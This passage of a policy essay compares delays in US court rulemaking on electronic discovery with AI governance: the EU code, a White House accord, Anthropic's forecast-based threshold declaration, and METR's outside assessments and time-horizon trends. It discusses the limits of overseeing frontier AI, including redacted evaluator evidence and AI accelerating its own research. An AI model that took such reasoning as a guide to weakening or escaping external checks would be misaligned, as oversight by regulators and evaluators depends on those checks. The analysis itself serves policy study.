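The administration's reply is that cooperation works better than regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance made this argument on the day of the signing. Trump added that the models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to inspect them, but the accord depends on outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta offered a better defence when he said "this is a start". Congress had no law ready. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that changes in the technology had made an earlier House task force report on AI obsolete, and that agreement had been hard to find. If the alternative was nothing, even loose promises that start within months are an improvement, provided they do not become a reason to put off a law.

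The promises may also gain some legal force indirectly. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice after the November elections, tells companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to make sure those commitments match what they say to Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. An official who found that a company had not done what it announced could at least question the company about it, and might have a claim that it misled people. The auditors' reports might be the best evidence of the failure.

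### Anthropic's threshold

Under the EU code, companies forecast when their models will pass the next level of risk. Anthropic has now declared, based on a forecast, that it has met one of its own thresholds. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and it applies whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. It is part of Anthropic's safety policy, which the company wrote and can amend.

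On 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported in an amended securities filing for potential buyers of its shares that it had met this threshold. The company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The case for acting on expectation is clear for this risk. If a model can help build its successor, the successor may arrive before anyone has finished measuring how much the first model helped. A company that waits for a clear result might have to design its safeguards after it needs them, while a false alarm would mean some extra work and perhaps a delay. The first edition of the International AI Safety Report called the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for strong evidence may act too late and those that act early may adopt measures that turn out to be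 useless.

A forecast is much harder to check than a test result. Anthropic wrote the threshold, made the forecast and decided that the forecast met the threshold. In this case it reached the more cautious answer. A company under more commercial pressure could just as sincerely forecast slow progress, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong until the progress had happened.

METR, an outside evaluator that tests AI systems, examined the question in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published five days before the filing. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025. It also found that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which suggests that an outside check can correct a company's account of itself.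 But Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, out of concern that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, though without the evidence everyone else has to take METR's estimate largely on trust.

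## What the cases share and which lessons carry over to AI

In a lawsuit, Anthropic could not so easily have withheld the evidence it removed from METR's assessment. The other side could have asked for it, and a judge could have ordered the company to show it to the opposing lawyers on condition that they kept it secret. People writing rules for AI capabilities often cannot count on such powers, as court rulemakers could.

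The table compares the cases. The AI texts written outside the courts have no first complaint to count from, so their delay runs from the formal request, the start of drafting or the signing.

| Case | Rule delay | Interim source of law | Instrument | First error | Correction | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-discovery | 9 to 10 years | *Zubulake*, local rules, Sedona Principles | National rules | *Rowe* test favoured whoever held the data | *Zubulake I*, 16 months later | Early discussions up 8 to 12 points, no comparison group |
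| Lost data | Nearly 12 years from the 2004 warnings | Conflicting circuit decisions | National rules of 2006 and 2015 | 2006 safe harbor protected few parties | New rule, nine years later | Fewer sanctions, counted from a peak year |
| Privileged e-mail sent by mistake | Almost 8 years | Conflicting decisions, private agreements | Act of Congress | 2006 procedure left open whether the privilege survived | Rule 502, 22 months later | A third of judges surveyed had never made the new order |
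| Machine-learning review | No rule | Decisions from 2012 on | Existing duty to search reasonably | Heavy reliance on one favourable study | Sampling in each case | Recall, estimated case by case |
| AI-generated evidence | At least 6 years, if adopted | Rules 702 and 901 | Draft national rules | First draft could cover faxes | Redraft, not yet published | None possible yet |
| Invented citations | No rule | Rule 11, standing orders | Sanctions | Fines too small to deter | Removal from the case | Sanctions still mounting in July 2026 |
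| EU standards | About 4 years | Interim guidance | Optional standards | Missed the 2025 deadline | Shortcuts, and duties postponed by up to 16 months | None yet |
| EU Code of Practice | 9 months of drafting | The AI Act's general duties | Optional code | Not yet known | Reviews, no expiry date | None yet |
| International AI Safety Report | 15 months to the first edition | – | Scientific summary | Yearly timetable too slow | Key Updates, within nine months | – |
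| White House accord | 4 months to the first standards | – | Voluntary promises | Auditors due before the standards | – | None yet |

Repairs took longest when many people had to agree on them. Scheindlin replaced the *Rowe* test by herself, and the scientists behind the safety report changed their own timetable. The 2006 safe harbor lasted nine years, although it protected few parties. Difficulty may explain part of the delay, since the hardest questions also divide people most.

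### What the courts could count on

A court rule could be late, vague or mildly wrong and still do some good, because litigation supplied much of what the rule lacked.

Disputes were common, so judges soon had to apply a bad test to new facts, and other judges could compare the results. Some AI problems also come up often. Lawyers have cited invented cases often enough for judges to see that small fines do not work. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and each releases a few a year. The disasters that the safety chapter of the EU code is meant to prevent may happen once or never, so nobody can build up a line of decisions from them.

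Litigants also had reasons to expose each other. The farmer searches the manufacturer's files for evidence that could win the case. Nobody is in that position with an AI developer. Rival developers cannot see each other's files, and they share an interest in light regulation.

Outside evaluators are the nearest substitute. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, the company drew on a staff survey whose sample and questions gave METR little information about the overall risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the August report. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed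 the company's early warning threshold.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR did much the same job as an opponent's expert witness, but without a judge to turn to. Anthropic supplied the data and could strike out anything that was not public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether the findings depended on what was missing. A table in the assessment lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Lawyers who withhold privileged documents have to give their opponents a similar list, but the opponents can then ask the judge to check it.

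The European Commission now has some of a judge's powers over developers, while the United States has only the accord, which nobody can enforce.

Finally, most errors in court were correctable. A company could repeat a poor document search, and a judge could make it pay for new interviews when e-mails turned up late. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. An overly strict rule causes some delay but can be loosened later, while an overly lax one might allow harm that no later amendment can undo.

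### General duties and who fills in the detail

The 2006 amendments told parties to discuss their data, excused them from searching sources that were too burdensome to search, and left the rest to the lawyers and the judge. Rulemakers have long argued about how much to leave to them. Marcus tells how John Henry Wigmore, who had written an enormous treatise on evidence, wanted a model code to settle every problem he had met in a lifetime of reading cases. Charles Clark, who had drafted the first civil rules, instead proposed a single rule that would admit evidence unless it was more prejudicial than useful and let the judge decide everything else.

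General wording stays useful as technology changes. A test based on burden still works after tapes become cheap to search, whereas the word "phonorecord" puzzled law students by 2004. The EU code is similarly general, letting each company define its own risk levels and safeguards. But in a lawsuit two sides argue over the details, while under the code the company writes them and sends them to a regulator. General wording therefore works for AI evidence, which always has an opposing party to challenge it. For AI capabilities, it works only where an outsider has both the right and the information to contest what the company wrote.

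General duties can also go unused. In 1983 the rulemakers strengthened Rule 11, under which lawyers vouch for what they file in court, and added Rule 26(g), a similar duty for discovery papers. People expected the two to matter equally. Marcus recalls that Rule 11 became the most prominent rule until the rulemakers narrowed it in 1993, while Rule 26(g) faded from attention.

### Local experiments and the strictest authority

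Marcus calls local rules a proving ground. The national cap on written questions and the ban adopted in 2000 on filing discovery papers with the court both started as local rules, though some of the districts had arguably exceeded their powers. These experiments were useful because anybody could read the rule and watch what lawyers did with it. The same is true of judges' orders on AI-drafted filings. AI companies' safety policies are experiments too, but the results stay inside the company unless it chooses to publish them.

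Local experiments also make sense only when their failures stay small. A bad local rule in Wyoming inconvenienced people who litigated there, but a state that demands too little of an AI developer puts people elsewhere at risk. Varying rules by place is therefore a reasonable way to learn how to regulate hiring software or police tools, but a poor way to learn how to regulate models that could help with a large cyberattack.

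National companies followed the strictest court partly because separate policies for each district were impractical. The same should be true of training and testing an AI model, which a developer does once for the whole world. So European testing duties may well set the standard elsewhere. Release is different, because a company can offer a model in one country and withhold it in another.

Following the strictest court was also expensive for companies, and they campaigned against its standard. Their campaign helped produce the 2015 rule on lost data, and *Residential Funding* no longer governs electronic data. If European law sets AI practice worldwide, it will probably face similar pressure. The EU has already postponed its law's high-risk duties.

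### Provisional safe harbors and early measurement

Drafters usually write the first safe harbor when they know least about the conduct it will protect. The 2006 safe harbor protected almost nobody, but one for AI could protect too much. If a European standard omits an important test, a company can omit it too and still be presumed to comply with the law. The committee's decision to leave some comments for the next edition makes such an omission more likely. The lesson that a first safe harbor should be treated as provisional applies fully to AI because it does not depend on having opposing parties or a judge.

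Nobody collected a baseline before December 2006, when the amendments took effect, and later surveys could not supply one. For example, Lee reports that plaintiffs' lawyers were more likely to report a discovery plan with provisions on electronic data after the amendments, but defendants' lawyers were not, even though both sides share the same plan. Counting the plans on file in a sample of courts before and after the change would have shown whether these provisions became more common. Fulbright & Jaworski asked company lawyers about the new rules in 2007 but had not repeated the question by the time Lee wrote.

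The evidence committee did better in January 2026, when it had judges surveyed about deepfakes before it proposed a rule. For AI capabilities, the equivalent would be counting incidents for a year or so before a duty takes effect. The American task force's planned reporting system could do this if it starts early and keeps its definitions fixed. Capability measures pose a further difficulty because they become outdated as models improve.

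### Whether the comparison misleads

A sceptic could fairly say that the rulemakers had an easier task with e-mail. Parties already had to hand over relevant documents, so the rulemakers only had to adapt a settled duty to a medium that every lawyer already used. Rules for AI capabilities have no settled duty behind them, and they concern systems that outsiders may never have used. Delay also did limited harm in the e-mail case. Some people lost lawsuits they should have won, and some companies stored too much data. Because the ten years ended tolerably, patience can look wiser than it was. A drug regulator, which requires proof of safety before anyone may sell the product, might be a better model than a court that hears complaints afterwards.

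The strongest reason to apply this history to AI is that it concerns committees more than e-mail. The fixed steps of rulemaking took up less than a quarter of the ten years, and disagreement accounted for much of the rest. Disagreement may also slow CEN and CENELEC, since dropping a vote does not help an unusually large committee agree sooner. The evidence on preservation came mostly from companies, and the special workshops for the EU code gave model developers a similar advantage. The committees that write AI rules have members and incentives similar to those of the court rulemakers, so they are likely to make similar mistakes.

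That reply does not answer the point about irreversible harm. Where one failure could do very great harm, the history of discovery cannot rebut the case for requiring approval before release.

### How far a capability moves while a rule is written

If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months and a rule takes *L* months to take effect, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in the meantime. The exponent is the number of doublings during the delay.

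METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up. In a January 2026 note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors put the increase over the previous nine months at about sixfold, or a doubling every three and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's plot as four months, and reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially after METR added much longer tasks in November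 2026.

| Delay (*L*) | Precedent | Growth at *d* = 7 | Growth at *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | White House accord, signing to first standards | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 9 months | Drafting of the EU code | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| 28 months | Electronic filing rule | 16 times | 128 times |
| 36 months | Upper end of the usual time for a court rule | 35 times | 512 times |
| 48 months | EU standards | 116 times | 4,096 times |
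| 72 months | AI evidence rules at the ordinary pace | about 1,250 times | about 262,000 times |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent. That is reassuring about the trend, but small errors in *d* make a large difference over three years. If *d* is 4.4 months instead of 4, the 512 becomes about 290, and if *d* is 3.6, it becomes 1,024.

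The formula also assumes that the doubling time, *d*, stays constant. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, and that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Suppose the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through a 36-month delay. The measure would double four and a half times in the first half and nine times in the second, growing about 11,600-fold. The doubled pace at Anthropic makes this conceivable, but the estimate of that speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

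### What a time horizon does not show

If a model has a horizon of 16 hours, multiplying that by 512 gives about 8,200 hours, or four years of one person's full-time work. The measure does not support the conclusion that AI will do four-year projects unaided by the time a rule begun today takes effect.

A horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works, and it allows for failure half the time. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most months-long projects involve other people and changing goals. METR warned in a January note that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, and that horizons differ greatly between fields. At that time, they were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen.

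Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For these systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are barely easier than tasks that take 30. So raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller gain than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

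The measure has also had trouble keeping up with the models. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the rest of its title describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure. Some of the new tasks call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

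*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. A gap is unsurprising, since METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. A constant gap would not affect the arithmetic, because the formula depends on how fast the horizon grows. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. If that lasts, the right *d* for real work is longer than four months, and a rulemaker has somewhat more time.

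A 512-fold rise in a score does not make a rule outdated to the same degree. The ideas the civil rules committee listed in October 2000 became law six years later with few changes, though the technology had changed a great deal. Numbers and named methods in a rule's text do go out of date. A rule that requires a company to run a particular test could be useless by the time it takes effect, because every new model might pass. A rule that requires the company to show that its safeguards match what its current models can do would still be useful, provided that somebody checks.

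### Remedies with a precedent

The evidence committee responded to delay by keeping its deepfake draft in reserve. Adopting the draft would still take 28 months of comment and approval, or seven doublings at a four-month doubling time. A reserve draft saves much more time if the approvals are also obtained in advance.

Civil Rule 87 provides emergency rules that have already been through the whole rulemaking process. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed courthouses, Congress asked the judiciary to consider rules for emergencies, and Rule 87 took effect on 1 December 2023. It allows the Judicial Conference to declare a civil rules emergency when extraordinary circumstances seriously impair a court's ability to follow the ordinary rules. The cause must be a threat to public health or safety, or people's inability to reach the court in person or electronically. The declaration brings the emergency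 rules into force, relaxing the methods for delivering court papers to a party and the deadlines for certain motions after judgment. A declaration lasts no more than 90 days, but the Conference can end it early or issue another.

The rule took 44 months and came too late for the emergency that prompted it, which the federal government had ended that May. It is also narrow, partly because judges could already adapt most civil rules at their discretion. But it settles in advance who decides, on what grounds, what changes and when the change ends.

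An AI version might let a named authority pause a release, or demand access for government testers, for 90 days at a time. The trigger is harder to design, because everybody can see that a courthouse has closed, but only the developer may know that a model has become dangerous. The power would go unused unless developers had a duty to report such dangers and faced a penalty for failing to do so. A power that is easy to trigger could also be misused against a company that has annoyed the government, which is a good reason to keep the time limit short and let a court review the decision.

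Another approach is to run a fast track and a slow one together. The safety panel does this with its Key Updates and yearly report, and judges did it unintentionally when they borrowed from the Sedona Principles while the committee deliberated. A fast text's weakness is that few people have had a say in it. The bankruptcy courts dealt with this in 2005 by adopting interim rules while the permanent version went out for comment. The European standards bodies instead removed steps from the slow track. It would be safer to let the fast version lapse unless the slow process confirms it.

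Review dates would have helped with the 2006 safe harbor, which nobody was required to revisit. A review three years after it took effect would have fallen in December 2009, when there were about 30 decisions to examine. AI rules should be reviewed more often. METR's measure roughly triples in a year if it doubles every seven months, and rises eightfold if it doubles every four, so any rule tied to a particular capability should be reviewed at least about once a year. General duties can be reviewed less frequently.

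### Designing the committee

A review is of little use if nobody remains to carry it out. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel et al., 2026), a report by a student research team at Stanford Law School, examines which institutions could oversee AI in policing, prosecution and the courts. It evaluates four American models by how easily a government can set them up, and by their expertise, openness, stability, influence and speed.

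| Model | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federal advisory committee | Quick to create, open to many interests | Can be short-lived |
| Legislative agency, such as the Government Accountability Office | Deep analysis, continuity | Far from daily practice |
| Sentencing commission | Representative members with a permanent research staff | Hard to create |
| Congressional committee | Sets the agenda quickly | Shifts with its leadership |

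No model did well on everything, but sentencing commissions, which write sentencing guidelines for judges and revise them as results come in, came closest. Astrachan and colleagues recommend a permanent two-tier body in which members who represent the affected interests make the decisions and a standing technical staff advises them. They first leaned towards a federal body but came to think that coordinated federal, state and local bodies were more feasible in current politics.

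Marcus once met a member of the American Law Institute, a body of eminent lawyers, who thought that creating a permanent committee on the federal rules was "the worst thing they ever did" because judges could have developed the law themselves. The history partly supports this view, since judges did work out the best ideas on electronic discovery, but only a body that still existed could replace the 2006 safe harbor. Astrachan and colleagues describe a contrasting case, the National Commission on Forensic Science, an advisory committee that was highly effective but short-lived. It makes sense to set an expiry date for a text but keep the body that revises it permanent.

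By these criteria, the court committees are stable and open, and their rules have the force of law. But they are slow, and they have depended on visitors for technical knowledge. The Federal Judicial Center's research staff conducts surveys for them but does not test software. When a public body lacks expertise, companies will sell it. Marcus reports that the e-discovery industry grew from almost nothing in 2001 or 2002 to forecast revenues of more than $4 billion for 2009, and that lawyers struggled to judge whether they needed the services. Astrachan and colleagues describe police departments and courts in much the same position today, with vendors approaching them directly.

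A committee on AI capabilities would also need access to what developers know, which none of the four models was built to provide. The Government Accountability Office is a partial precedent, because agencies must respond to its recommendations even though it cannot compel them to follow them. If developers likewise had to answer an evaluator's findings in writing, and give a regulator the unredacted version in confidence, the developer would have had to reply to METR's doubts about the February risk report, and the regulator could have checked that reply.
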